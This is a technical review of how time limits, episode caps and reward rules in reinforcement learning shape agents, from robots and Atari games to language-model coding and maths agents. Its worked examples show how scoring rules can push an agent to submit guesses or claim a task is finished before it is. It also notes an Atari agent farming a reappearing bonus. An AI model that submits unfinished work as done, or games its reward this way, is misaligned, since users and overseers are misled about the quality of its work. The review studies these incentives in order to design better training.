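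In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) adapted SAC (soft actor-critic), which also uses a replay buffer, to train legged robots in large simulations. To bootstrap efficiently at time-outs, they store the last observation before each reset and recompute its value whenever the learner samples that move, because a saved value would go out of date as the policy changed. With this change, better-calibrated exploration and faster spread of rewards, SAC matched PPO on seven robots. They did not test the time-out change separately, so their result supports current practice but does not replicate the 2018 findings.

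*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives a more direct test of a different kind of cutoff, in which a human expert can stop a robot during fine-tuning. When the learner treated the stop as termination, the robot learned to put avoiding stops above everything else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when the reward added during fine-tuning was always zero, so a cutoff can act as a penalty that the reward doesn't include. The paper's remedy was to treat the stop as truncation and keep the value of the next state.

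### Time limits in Atari games

On Atari games, a standard test of reinforcement learning since the early 2010s, an agent's score can depend a lot on the length of the test alone. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, almost without a time limit and scored it at three test lengths. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record, its mean over 58 games was 14.9% at 5 minutes, 17.1% at 30 minutes and 24.5% with no limit. The median rose only from 2.35% to 2.83%, so a few games account for most of the gain. They trained once per game on all 58 games and five times per game on 14 of them.

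Higher scores in longer games don't necessarily mean better play. In Atlantis and Enduro, the agent never dies, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5. Toromanoff and colleagues changed the test length but not the training cap, so their comparison provides no evidence about habits learned under a cap.

*Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) reports one case in which the episode limit used in training changed. Its agent stopped improving at 3.24 million points in Atlantis because it was hitting the limit. Without the limit, it scored 62 million. But that one long game filled half of the replay buffer, and the agent lost some of its skill at the start of Atlantis. After that game ended, it lost a few games quickly before recovering to 30 million. Very long episodes can therefore crowd out practice at the beginning of a task.

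The limit can also change which strategy is best. *Atari-5* (2022) gives the example of Demon Attack, a shooting game in which a short limit favours taking risks to score quickly and a long one favours staying alive. An agent trained with the short limit and tested with the long one would take too many risks, though the paper does not test this.

Researchers have disagreed about whether to limit game time at all. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend letting games run for up to 100 hours and stopping only after five minutes without any reward. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) defends a 30-minute limit because it rewards agents that score quickly and because an agent can circle forever in games such as Kangaroo. A rule based on reward does not catch every loop. In Bank Heist, Rainbow kept collecting the same reappearing bonus until time ran out.

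*PUZZLES* (2024) trained agents on logic puzzles and found that raising the training limit from 10,000 to 100,000 steps did not improve performance. But ending an episode once the agent had visited exactly the same state more than 10 times raised the share of puzzles solved from 25.2% to 31.5%. Rewards in these puzzles are sparse, as they are in coding tasks, and most of the extra steps were probably wasted.

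### Removing the limit and letting the agent choose

The broadest recent study of training without time limits is *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025). Wan and colleagues removed resets from five MuJoCo tasks and ran four algorithms 10 times each, for 3 million steps per run. On three of the tasks, every algorithm failed to learn a reasonable policy in most runs. The researchers then added a small random chance of a reset at every step. With the best of three reset rates, SAC's improvement over a random policy grew by 1,384% on a swimming robot and by 201% on a humanoid that has to stand up.

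The resets helped the humanoid get out of poor positions that it could not escape by exploring, and they kept the swimmer near familiar states. Without resets, the recorded angle of the swimmer's front tip drifted ever further from zero, so the agent kept receiving new values for the same physical pose. These results support training with short episodes, provided that the learner handles the cutoffs correctly.

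In another experiment, Wan and colleagues removed the time limit but kept resets when a robot fell. One set of agents counted the rewards after a fall, minus a penalty of 10, and the other counted rewards only up to the fall. Over a 10,000-step test, the humanoid trained with SAC earned 8.0 points per step and fell about 164 times in the first case, while in the second it earned 6.2 and fell once or twice. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the falls from 215 to 2 with almost no loss of reward. How often an agent lets an episode end therefore depends strongly on how heavily training penalizes the ending.

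The study also let agents decide when to reset by adding an action that sets the probability of a reset at each step. These agents often did about as well as agents with fixed rules, and PPO did better on HalfCheetah and Ant. On the humanoid, all the algorithms did much worse, and one finished below the level of random play under the fixed rules.

These agents are the most similar to a coding agent that chooses when to submit, but a reset gives the robot a fresh start and more reward to earn. Submitting ends the run and fixes its score, so the coding agent has to judge whether its work is finished, which none of the simulated robots or game players had to do.

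## How training scores a language-model run that hits the cap

Most language-model trainers have no value estimate to add when a run is cut off, so the score they give an unfinished run strongly affects whether a coding agent learns to check its work or just to submit in time.

### One reward, compared with the rest of the group

In the usual setup, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns one reward when it ends. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSeer*, trained a web-search agent with 8 runs per question, while *Long-MDR* collects 16. The trainer then compares each run with the others on the same task. *Long-MDR* subtracts the average reward of the other runs:

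$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Here r_i is the reward of run i, G is the number of runs in the group, and A_i is the run's advantage. Training makes every token the model wrote in that run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose eight runs attempt the same bug. Three fix it, three submit a wrong patch, and two hit the cap and score zero. Each successful run has an advantage of 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71. The wrong submissions and the truncated runs all have an advantage of 0 − 3/7, or about −0.43. Training makes everything in the truncated runs less likely, including the turns in which the model correctly located the fault. If the other six runs had all succeeded, each truncated run would have had an advantage of about −0.86. A score of zero therefore works as a penalty that grows as the model succeeds more often.

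If every run in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This often happens when tasks are hard and caps are tight. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), Fu, Frans and colleagues selected maths problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts at about 8,000 tokens each. When they rewarded only correct final answers, about 0.2% of the runs were usable for training.

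GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm of this type, also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Long-MDR* leaves that step out because the division magnifies small differences. Without it, two runs that score 0.80 and 0.30 get advantages of +0.50 and −0.50, and two runs whose scores differ by 0.02 get +0.02 and −0.02. With it, both pairs would get the same advantages. Under a length penalty, if every run in a group is correct and one is slightly shorter, the division turns that small difference in length into a strong push towards brevity.

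Like a value estimate, the group average gives the trainer something to compare a reward with. But it is one number for the whole task, the same for a run about to succeed at turn 20 as for one stuck in a loop, so the trainer cannot use it to estimate the rewards that the cap removed.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an agent is fixing a bug under a cap of 20 turns. At turn 15 it has a patch with a 40% chance of being right. Ten more turns of testing would raise that to 90%, but would end at turn 25, after the cap. A right patch earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0 unless the rule says otherwise, and there is no discounting. The table gives the average reward for each choice.

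| Scoring rule | Submit at turn 15 | Keep testing | Favoured choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at the cap | 0.4 | 0 | Submit |
| −0.5 at the cap | 0.4 | −0.5 | Submit |
| −1 for a wrong submission, zero at the cap | −0.2 | 0 | Keep testing |
| Masking | 0.4 | No update | Neither |
| Forced submission at the cap | 0.4 | 0.4 | Neither |
| Length penalty rising from 0 at turn 12 to 1 at turn 20 | 0.025 | −1 | Submit |
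| Estimated value added at the cap | 0.4 | 0.9 | Keep testing |

### Zero reward

If a run that hits the cap gets zero reward, the agent is better off submitting a patch with a 1% chance of being right than working past turn 20, however much the extra work would improve the patch.

In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this rule to shorten the reasoning of models that answer maths questions. They discard everything beyond a token limit before scoring, so a correct answer that comes after the limit earns nothing. The prompt states the limit. Their starting model averaged 10,355 tokens per answer across four tests, so starting with a limit of 2,000 would have cut off many answers. They therefore also tried lowering the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000.

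After each stage, they considered only versions of the model whose accuracy on two older sets of competition problems had fallen by no more than a tenth, and kept the one with the shortest answers. This guards against a model that shortens its answers by guessing, at least on similar problems. The reward has no such safeguard, because dropping a useful check saves tokens just as dropping a redundant restatement of the problem does.

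### Negative rewards

Some trainers subtract points instead of only withholding them. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes training a language model with a token limit per response that varies by type of task. The trainer truncates responses that exceed the limit and penalizes them. Kimi Team explains that reinforcement learning tends to make responses longer, and that outside difficult reasoning the benefit often does not justify the extra tokens. The description does not give the size of the penalty.

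If hitting the cap earns zero reward, an agent whose patch is certainly wrong scores zero whether it submits or runs out of turns. If hitting the cap earns −0.5, the agent scores higher by submitting the wrong patch, which gives it a direct incentive to claim completion prematurely.

Penalising wrong submissions works the other way. If a wrong patch costs 1, submitting at turn 15 earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 on average, and running out of turns earns 0. More generally, let c be the penalty for a wrong submission and d the penalty at the cap. The agent does better to submit only if its chance of being right, p, satisfies

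$$p > \frac{c - d}{1 + c}$$

With c = 1 and d = 0, the threshold is 50%. Raising d to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 25%, and at d = 1 the agent should submit anything with a chance of working. A trainer who penalises both outcomes therefore has to consider the gap between the two penalties as well as their size.

A penalty for wrong submissions can also teach the agent to give up early. If stopping without submitting scores zero, the agent can avoid the penalty on a hard task by stopping at turn 2 instead of continuing to turn 20.

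*Long-MDR* uses small penalties to discourage both stopping too soon and running on too long. A judge model scores the final answer from 0 to 1. Training then subtracts 0.10 from an unsuccessful run that used fewer than three tools, and another 0.10 if the agent used up a turn's token allowance without producing a tool call or a correct answer. It also subtracts 0.10 each for stalled, repetitive phrases in unsuccessful runs and for near-identical searches in any run. A fully correct answer gets an extra 0.10 if the environment did not have to instruct the agent to use a tool.

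The total score can't fall below zero, which weakens the penalty for stopping early. A run that gives a completely wrong answer after two searches scores 0, the same as a completely wrong run that used all 75 tool turns. The penalty therefore gives an agent that expects to fail completely no reason to keep trying. It lowers the score only when the judge has given the answer partial credit, for example from 0.3 to 0.2.

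### Masking

Masking leaves truncated runs out of the update. In the example, no run that keeps testing finishes before turn 20, so the model learns nothing about that choice. The runs that submit at turn 15 are compared only with one another. Correct patches get positive advantages and wrong patches get negative ones, so the advantages cancel out on average for the decision to submit at turn 15. The model can still learn from these runs how to write better patches.

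This holds only if the truncated runs are also left out of the group average. Suppose half the runs keep testing, and the trainer removes them from the update but counts them as zeros in the average. The average falls to 0.2, and the submitting runs score 0.2 above it, so training makes early submission more likely. Two programs described as masking truncated runs could therefore produce different habits.

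The result also changes if some of the longer runs finish in time. Suppose a quarter of the testing runs finish by turn 20, with a 90% chance of being right. Under zero reward, testing averages 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, which is still worse than the 0.4 from submitting at turn 15. Under masking, only the testing runs that finished count, and they average 0.9, so testing looks better than submitting.

Masking corrects for the cap in this case, but it may overcorrect. An agent that submits only when it is nearly certain, and otherwise runs until the cap, would score very well on the runs that aren't masked. Masking also doesn't discourage endless loops, which are one reason for having a cap.

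Fu and colleagues mask truncated runs to reduce the pressure towards short answers. In their test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained under a cap of about 4,000 tokens solved 19.1% of a set of long synthetic maths problems with masking and 17.1% without it. This is weak evidence that masking helps, because the difference is small and the comparison gives a single figure for each version. Dividing by the standard deviation had a larger effect in the same set of tests, cutting the success rate to 7.1%.

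### Forced submission

Under forced submission, the harness submits the agent's current work at turn 20. In the example, the patch is unchanged after five turns of testing, so it still has a 40% chance of being right. The agent therefore does equally well whether it submits at turn 15 or continues.

Small changes to the example break the tie. If the first five turns of testing had already raised the chance to 60%, continuing would be better because it would earn 0.6. If the agent were halfway through rewriting a file at turn 20, the submitted work might not run, and submitting at turn 15 would be better. Forced submission therefore encourages an agent to keep its work usable while improving it, which is also sensible when it does not know its budget. Work that would improve the result only after turn 20 gets no credit.

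Fu and colleagues forced answers in a task that gave the model several arithmetic puzzles, one per turn, with about 500 tokens for each. When the model ran out of tokens on one puzzle, it sometimes kept working on it in the next turn. They prevented this by ending the model's reasoning 50 tokens before the end of each turn and making it begin its answer.

Cutting a model's reasoning short can also make its answer wrong. In an example from Hou and colleagues, a model that had not been trained for brevity had to answer after 2,000 tokens. It had not yet found the mistake in its reasoning, so its answer was wrong.

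### Graded length penalties

A graded penalty affects the agent before it reaches the cap. In the table, the penalty starts after turn 12 and rises evenly to 1 at turn 20. A submission at turn 15 is penalised by 3/8, which leaves an average reward of 0.025. Submitting a patch at turn 12 with only a 30% chance of being right would give an average reward of 0.3. The agent therefore does better by submitting a worse patch three turns earlier, even though turn 15 is well inside the cap.

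He and colleagues apply a penalty of this shape to the length of the agent's output. The penalty is zero up to an expected length, rises to 1 at a hard limit, and stays at 1 beyond it. A correct answer earns at most 1, so a correct answer beyond the hard limit scores no more than a short wrong one.

Their agent can also submit more than once. After each submission, it sees a score for how well its answer matches the correct one, and it can keep searching if the score is too low. The reward shrinks with every attempt, because training multiplies the answer's score r by a factor α for each submission:

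$$R_{\text{correct}} = r \cdot \alpha^{T}$$

T is the number of submissions. If α were 0.9, a correct first answer would earn 0.9 and a correct third answer about 0.73. Under this rule, an agent could submit an answer that has a 40% chance of being correct and, if it was wrong, keep working with only a small reduction in the reward it could still earn.

He and colleagues wanted their agent to search for longer, and they criticise earlier search agents for stopping as soon as they had a superficially plausible answer. In their final tests, the agent could submit only one answer, which would have put an agent that had learned to submit answers to find out whether they were right at a disadvantage. A user asking a new question can't supply the score either.

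The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every turn, and it can teach an agent to give up even when there is no cap. At 0.03 per turn, the agent in the example averages 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05 if it works for 15 turns and submits, but gets −0.03 if it stops after one turn without trying.

*CARE-PO* (2026), a method for training agents to use fewer tool calls, calculates the reward by multiplying the value of what the agent delivers by an efficiency factor, so a run that delivers nothing scores below every run that delivers, however few calls it makes. The method also measures the number of calls relative to an estimate of how many the task needs. One extra call is a third of the estimate for a three-call task but only a tenth for a ten-call task, so the pressure to use fewer calls is weaker on longer tasks.

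*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains search agents with an accuracy reward, a length penalty and a bonus for unused budget. The basic bonus for a correct answer is the share of the budget left. With a budget of 20, a correct answer at turn 15 earns a basic bonus of 0.25 and one at turn 10 earns 0.5. The method then scales the bonus by comparing each run with the most efficient correct run in its group. A wrong answer earns no bonus, however early it comes.

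Yang and colleagues describe LEASH, a method that increases the penalty during training when answers exceed a target length and relaxes it when they are shorter. This keeps the average length near the target. But a fixed target has the same weakness as a fixed cap, because a few tasks may need answers far longer than average.

### An estimated value at the cutoff

Adding an estimated value at the cutoff is the language-model version of the bootstrapping that worked in simulated control. At turn 20, the testing run in the example is halfway through work that would succeed 90% of the time. A perfect estimate would credit it with 0.9, so continuing would score higher than submitting at turn 15. Any estimate above 0.4 would lead to the same choice, but an estimate of 0.3 would favour early submission again.

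The estimate is hard to learn if no training run goes past turn 20, because the trainer never observes how often a half-tested patch ends up right. Pardo and colleagues avoided this problem in their gridworld by starting some episodes close to the goal. A trainer of coding agents could imitate this by saving the state of some runs at turn 15 and starting new episodes from there, each with its own 20 turns. Those episodes would reach turn 35 of the original task, where the trainer could observe the 90% success rate.

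POPE, a method Fu and colleagues used as a comparison, does something similar for maths problems. It gives the model the start of a reference solution and asks it to continue, so the model practises the later part of a problem without first having to reach it by itself.

Fu and colleagues' own method gives truncated runs partial credit. A language model extracts the intermediate results from a reference solution, such as an equation that has to be derived along the way. A second model counts how many of these a run has reached, and the run keeps that credit even if it never produces an answer. A run that reaches the right answer gets full credit, even if it takes a different route.

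To choose the instructions for the counting model, the researchers gave the training model increasingly long parts of a reference solution and recorded how often it succeeded from each point. A value estimate tries to predict this success rate. The rank correlation between the count and the success rate was 0.856 with the chosen instructions, compared with 0.768 for a standard set, where 1 is perfect agreement. The partial credit is therefore a rough substitute for the missing value estimate.

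It differs in that a run that submits a wrong answer also keeps its partial credit, which affects the value of submitting early. If the agent in the example has reached half of the intermediate results by turn 15 and reaches no more before the cap, a right patch earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.5. Submitting then averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and continuing earns 0.5. Early submission is still better, but by 0.2 instead of 0.4.

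If the agent had no chance of finishing within the cap, both choices would earn 0.5 and the incentive to guess would disappear. Fu and colleagues propose this to explain why their model learned to guess early when trained with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, but not with a cap of about 4,000, which was too short for it to solve any of the problems.

### Raising the cap to 100 turns

Suppose the agent was trained with a 20-turn cap that gave zero reward when hit, and it now has a budget of 100 turns. If it tested until turn 25, it would succeed 90% of the time. But at turn 15 the model sees exactly the same text as in training, with no sign that the cap has gone, so its probabilities for the next action are also the same. It submits and succeeds 40% of the time.

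Agents trained under other rules would behave differently. The agent that lost a point for wrong submissions and the agent trained with a good value estimate both learned to continue at turn 15, and they now reach turn 25 and succeed 90% of the time. Masking and forced submission gave the agent no reason to prefer either choice in the basic example, so an agent trained with either rule would mostly keep whatever tendency it had before training. The budget would then matter only if the original model was inclined to test.

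Telling the agent its budget can help, provided the number varied during training. Hou and colleagues state the limit in every prompt, but it stays the same within each stage. If a model has only seen "20 turns", the reward has not trained it to respond to "100 turns", though it might generalise sensibly from other experience. *CARE-PO* trains the model with low and high effort settings that the user can choose between later, so the model has practised changing its behaviour in response to an instruction.

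Varying the cap helps even if the agent never learns what the cap is. Suppose half the training episodes have a cap of 20 turns and half a cap of 100. If hitting the cap gives zero reward, testing succeeds only in the episodes with the 100-turn cap and earns 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 on average, slightly more than the 0.4 from submitting at turn 15. Testing earns more on average whenever more than four episodes in nine allow at least 25 turns.

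Further training with a cap of 100 might also correct the habit, but only if the model still sometimes continues past turn 15. If training has reduced the chance of that to 1%, a group of 16 runs has about a 15% chance of containing at least one run that continues. The other groups provide no evidence that continuing is better.

### Timeouts and the loss of long runs

A wall-clock timeout ends a run after a fixed number of minutes. A ten-minute test suite counts as one turn under a turn cap but uses a third of a 30-minute timeout, so a timeout can discourage slow checks even when the turn cap is generous. Whether a run times out also depends on conditions outside the agent's control, such as how busy the machines are, so the same sequence of actions might finish in one run and time out in another.

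A few slow runs can hold up the whole group, so trainers have good reason not to wait for them. In *Long-MDR*, generating the runs for one update took an average of 14.8 minutes for the first five updates and 25.3 minutes after that, with a peak of 36.2 minutes. A trainer can instead score the late runs as zero, drop them or let them finish later.

Suppose the cap in the example is now 100 turns, half the runs submit at turn 15 and half test until turn 25. If the trainer waits for every run, the group average is 0.65. The testing runs score 0.25 above it and the others 0.25 below, so training favours testing. If a timeout removes every testing run, the remaining runs average 0.4 and the model gets no signal about whether to test. If the trainer scores the late runs as zero, the average is 0.2 and training favours early submission.

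Dropping runs that hit the cap removes evidence that would have corrected a habit of stopping early, but it does not by itself reward short runs, as long as the trainer recalculates the average reward without the dropped runs. If the trainer subtracted no average, the push toward stopping early would be stronger, because every successful short run would make early submission more likely and no long runs would offset this.

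Late runs also tend to do worse than the rest. In *Long-MDR*, incorrect runs used more tool calls on average than correct ones at every point in training. A timeout would then discard a disproportionate share of failures, making the success rate among the remaining runs higher than the model's true rate. If long tasks matter, the timeout would also tend to discard the runs that the trainer most needs to learn from, although many of those runs may be loops that would have failed even with unlimited time.

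Kimi Team avoid dropping slow runs by pausing them and resuming them in the next round of training. The model's weights change between rounds, so the early turns of a resumed run come from an older version of the model than the later ones. The run's final result is still eventually available for training. The token limit on each response still applies, so pausing saves runs delayed by slow tools but not those in which the model writes too much.

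## Experiments on token caps in single answers

When a language model answers a maths question in a single response, that response is the whole episode, and the cap limits its length in tokens. Several research groups have raised this cap partway through training, which can show whether answers shortened by a tight cap grow longer again, but their results conflict.

Most of these groups measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems from an American school competition. With so few problems, chance affects the score a lot, so researchers have the model attempt each one many times. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the standard error of an AIME 2024 score at 1.8 percentage points with 16 attempts per problem and 0.7 points with 64.

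### Raising the cap during training

Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason at length by imitating a much larger one, DeepSeek-R1. They first capped its responses at about 8,000 tokens. A correct answer scored 1 and anything else scored 0, with no length penalty. The scoring program looked for the answer only after the model's reasoning, so a response that hit the cap mid-reasoning scored 0.

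The model learned to compress its reasoning to fit the cap. Its accuracy fell at first and took 1,000 to 2,000 training steps to recover. The researchers then raised the cap to 16K. Within 500 steps, the average answer on the training problems grew from about 4K to 6.5K tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. Both then levelled off. Chen and colleagues report a similar trend when they raised the cap to 24K and 32K.

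The model had scored 55.5% before any of this training, so the long stage at 8K only brought it back to its starting score. The larger cap probably caused much of the gain that followed, but the researchers also raised the number of attempts per question from 8 to 16, which gives the trainer a better comparison within each group. They describe no run that stayed at 8K for the extra 500 steps.

The choice of training problems also mattered. In the 24K stage, training on all 49,000 problems raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.3%, while training on only the 2,200 that the model had solved in at most 6 of 16 attempts raised it to 65.9%. A larger cap may do little if most of the training problems don't need the extra tokens.

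Chen and colleagues also tested whether the 8K stage helped. They compared three schedules on the same data: 8K to 16K to 24K, 16K to 24K, and 24K throughout. The schedule that started at 16K led at first, but the one that started at 8K overtook it during its 16K stage and stayed ahead. Training at 24K throughout took much longer and barely improved the model.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar comparison with the same starting model. One version trained with a 16K-token cap throughout, and the other with an 8K cap until step 540 and a 16K cap after that. The second version's answer length and accuracy began to rise as soon as the cap did. About 500 steps later, it had caught up with the first at roughly 60% on AIME 2024, and its training took about 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps. The scores come from only eight attempts per problem, so the comparison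 could miss a difference of a few points.

The report also works out what a tight cap rewards. If truncated answers earn zero, the average reward is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do:

$$J = p_{\text{finish}} \times r_{\text{finish}}$$

Suppose 60% of answers finish and 70% of those are right, for an average reward of 0.42. If the model shortens its reasoning so that 95% finish and 55% of those are right, the average reward rises to 0.52, even though the finished answers are less accurate.

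When the Skywork researchers began training with an 8K-token cap, it cut off about 40% of answers. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose while the accuracy of finished answers dropped sharply, so the model was gaining reward by finishing more often. After that, the finished answers slowly became more accurate. The early drop doesn't prove that the reasoning got worse, because the answers that finished at the start were probably mostly to easier problems, and the model finished more of the harder ones as its answers got shorter.

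### Raising the limit only at test time

In those experiments, the model continued training after the cap rose. A user who raises the cap on a finished model does not train it further, so the more relevant test is to keep the model fixed and raise only the cap on its answers.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* tests a model trained only with an 8K-token cap by letting it write up to 32K tokens per answer on AIME 2024. Its answers averaged about 5.4K tokens, compared with 12.5K for the model it was trained from. Nothing in its input indicated that the cap had changed. When the researchers resumed training with larger caps, its answers grew longer and more accurate.

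The habit did no visible harm on this test, because the 8K model was about as accurate as the original, which seems to have used many of its 12.5K tokens on unnecessary text. But the 8K model could still have gained from longer reasoning, which it did not attempt. When Chen and colleagues also tested with a limit of about 32K, their model scored 55% at the end of its 8K stage and 62% after 500 steps at 16K. The model benefited from the extra room only after it had trained with a higher cap.

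An average over AIME problems could also hide losses on the few that need very long answers. Comparing the 8K model with the original on only the problems where the original's correct answers are longest would show whether the 8K model had learned to rush under the cap.

### When the lost length did not return

*GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report on a large language model, reaches the opposite conclusion about staged caps. Using a smaller experimental model, its researchers compared training with a 64K cap throughout against training in stages that worked up to 64K. The staged version suffered what they call an irreversible drop in performance. Its average answer became shorter in the early stages, and the final 64K stage did not make up the loss. The version with the 64K cap throughout kept improving and performed better in the end.

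The researchers' explanation is that the model had already learned to write answers of up to 64K tokens during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and that the shorter caps made it "unlearn" that ability.

None of these teams ran an experiment that would settle why their results differ. One plausible reason is how short the first cap was relative to the model's usual answers. The Skywork model averaged 12.5K tokens on AIME, and the 8K cap left about 60% of its training answers intact. If a model usually writes 40K tokens, an 8K cap would truncate nearly all its answers. In most groups of attempts, every attempt would then earn zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. The few remaining groups would reward only unusually short answers.

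The text lost to a cap may also matter more for some models than for others. The Skywork model could drop more than half of its tokens without losing accuracy. When the GLM-4.5 researchers removed the half of their fine-tuning prompts with the shortest responses, scores on maths and science rose by 2% to 4%. A model that has learned mainly from problems that need long answers may be able to drop fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

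The length of the final stage also matters, because the loss can be called "irreversible" only within the training that the researchers ran. Chen and colleagues' model took more than 1,000 steps to recover from the 8K cap, even before the cap was raised. If the last stage of the GLM-4.5 experiment was short, a slower recovery would look like a permanent loss.

Recovery also requires the model to occasionally produce a long answer, since training can reinforce only answers the model samples. The Skywork researchers sampled with high randomness and added a term to the training objective that kept the model's word choices from becoming too predictable. Chen and colleagues updated their model only once per batch of answers, because several updates per batch made its choices nearly fixed after about 100 steps. The GLM-4.5 researchers also tried to preserve variety by raising the randomness whenever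 the reward stopped improving, so a lack of variety is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The studies also differ in how well training at full length from the start worked. Staged caps looked good in *AceReason-Nemotron* partly because training at 24K from the start achieved so little. In the GLM-4.5 experiment, training at full length from the start worked well, so staged caps were compared with a stronger baseline.

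I think the difference is probably one of degree, with the harm growing as the first cap cuts off more of what the model usually writes. A direct test would be to start training several copies of one model at different caps, then train them all at the same large cap.

### Length overfitting and Toggle

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) uses the term "length overfitting" for a failure in which models trained under rigid token budgets often don't use extra tokens on hard problems and fall back on truncated reasoning. Kimi Team observed this after training earlier models with token limits. The paper mentions it as motivation for a new training method and gives no measurements, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments on staged caps.

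The method, Toggle, alternates between two training phases, switching after a fixed number of updates. In the budget-limited phase, a correct answer earns a reward only if it fits within a token budget for that problem. In the standard phase, any correct answer within the model's maximum length earns a reward.

At the start of training, the trainer sets each problem's budget to a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's own correct answers. For example, if five of eight attempts succeed, with lengths of 6K, 8K, 10K, 14K and 22K tokens, a 50th-percentile budget is 10K tokens. The budget stays fixed for the rest of training.

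The budget applies only when the model's success rate in the current group of attempts reaches a threshold. Below the threshold, every correct answer earns its reward whatever its length, so the model can write long answers to problems it usually fails. With a threshold of 50%, a group with five successes out of eight would be subject to the 10K budget, and a group with three would not.

The trainer calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward. If the model makes the same eight attempts in the budget-limited phase, three get a reward of 1, so the average is 3/8. The correct 22K answer gets 0, and its advantage of −3/8 makes it less likely. In the standard phase, five attempts get a reward of 1, the average is 5/8, and the same answer has an advantage of +3/8. Its advantages cancel out over the two phases, while the correct 6K answer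 has positive advantages in both, +5/8 and +3/8. Under a rigid budget, the 22K answer would have a negative advantage every time.

Toggle therefore favours shorter answers on problems that the model mostly solves, without steadily suppressing longer ones. When Kimi Team applied it to an earlier model, K2 Thinking, output fell by 25% to 30% on average and performance barely changed. Training only on maths and programming also shortened answers to general science questions and slightly reduced their accuracy.

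The token savings came partly from fewer repeated verifications and mechanical calculations. Checking the same line of a maths answer three times is probably wasteful, but the reward in Toggle, like the one in *ThinkPrune*, might also remove useful checks.

These results show that Toggle saves tokens, but not how well it prevents length overfitting. A direct test would be to train one model with Toggle and another with only the budget-limited phase, then give both hard problems and far more tokens than the budget.

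### Answers before and after capped training

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 100 text-based games, capping its output at 4,096 tokens per turn. They then tested it under several token limits on 3,100 reasoning problems that it had to answer in a single turn, with three attempts at each. The table gives its accuracy before and after training.

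| Limit per answer at test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 21.2% | 23.4% |
| 8K tokens | 44.1% | 53.3% |
| 16K tokens | 54.2% | 62.6% |
| 32K tokens | 56.0% | 63.5% |

With a 32K-token limit, training cut the average answer from about 12.1K tokens to 7.7K and the share of answers that hit the limit from 22.55% to 6.54%. The answers also became more accurate, so shortening them did no overall harm here.

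The trained model's answers also averaged nearly twice its training cap of 4,096 tokens per turn, and its accuracy rose by about nine points when the test limit went from 8K to 16K. The last doubling of the test limit raised its accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with 1.8 for the original model, but the trained model was more accurate at every limit.

The penalty for exceeding the cap in this experiment may have been unusually mild. The model lost a turn in the game when its response contained no valid action, whereas a truncated maths answer usually earns no reward. The games also look quite different from the test problems, so a habit of writing short moves might not carry over to longer questions.

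On a separate set of 183 competition maths problems, with a limit of 65,500 tokens, accuracy was 78.55% before training and 78.42% after. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −2.5 to +2.2 points, which rules out a large overall loss but not a small one.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained two more copies of the model, one on maths and one on programming, with a much larger cap of 32,768 tokens per answer. Average answers became shorter in both, and the models hit the limit less often on the reasoning problems, so answers can shrink without a tight cap. The game-trained model, which had the tightest cap, scored 1.19 points above the maths-trained one at the 32K limit, although the maths-trained model led at 2K and 8K. If the cap had caused strong length overfitting, the game-trained model should have done worse at the larger limits. But the three versions differed in subject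 matter as well as caps, and the researchers trained each only once.

### How the loss function changes length

The loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model, can also change the length of answers whatever the cap. In GRPO's original form, the trainer averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over the answers. A simplified version is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|y_j|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_j|} A_j \log \pi(y_{j,t})$$

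Here M is the number of answers, |y_j| is the length of answer j in tokens, A_j is its advantage, and π(y_{j,t}) is the probability the model gave to token t of that answer.

Dividing by the length gives each token in a short answer more weight. If a 2,000-token answer and a 10,000-token answer are both correct and have the same advantage, training reinforces each token of the shorter one five times as strongly. This favours short answers on problems that the model usually solves. Each token of a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty than each token of a short one, so the division can make answers longer on problems that the model usually fails.

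The usual remedy is to weight every token equally by dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch. *GLM-4.5* compares the two formulas in training on programming problems and reports that equal weights led to much faster learning, reduced the length bias and suppressed overly simple answers.

This bias can't explain the shortening in the other experiments. The Skywork researchers, Chen and colleagues, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues all gave tokens equal weight, and their models still wrote less.

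Penalties on long failures are a more likely cause. At each point in its reasoning, a model can continue or wrap up. A truncated answer contains only decisions to continue, so when the trainer makes everything in it less likely, wrapping up becomes more likely. Small changes add up over a long text. A model with a 10% chance of wrapping up after every 1,000 tokens writes 10,000 tokens on average, and one with a 15% chance writes about 6,700.

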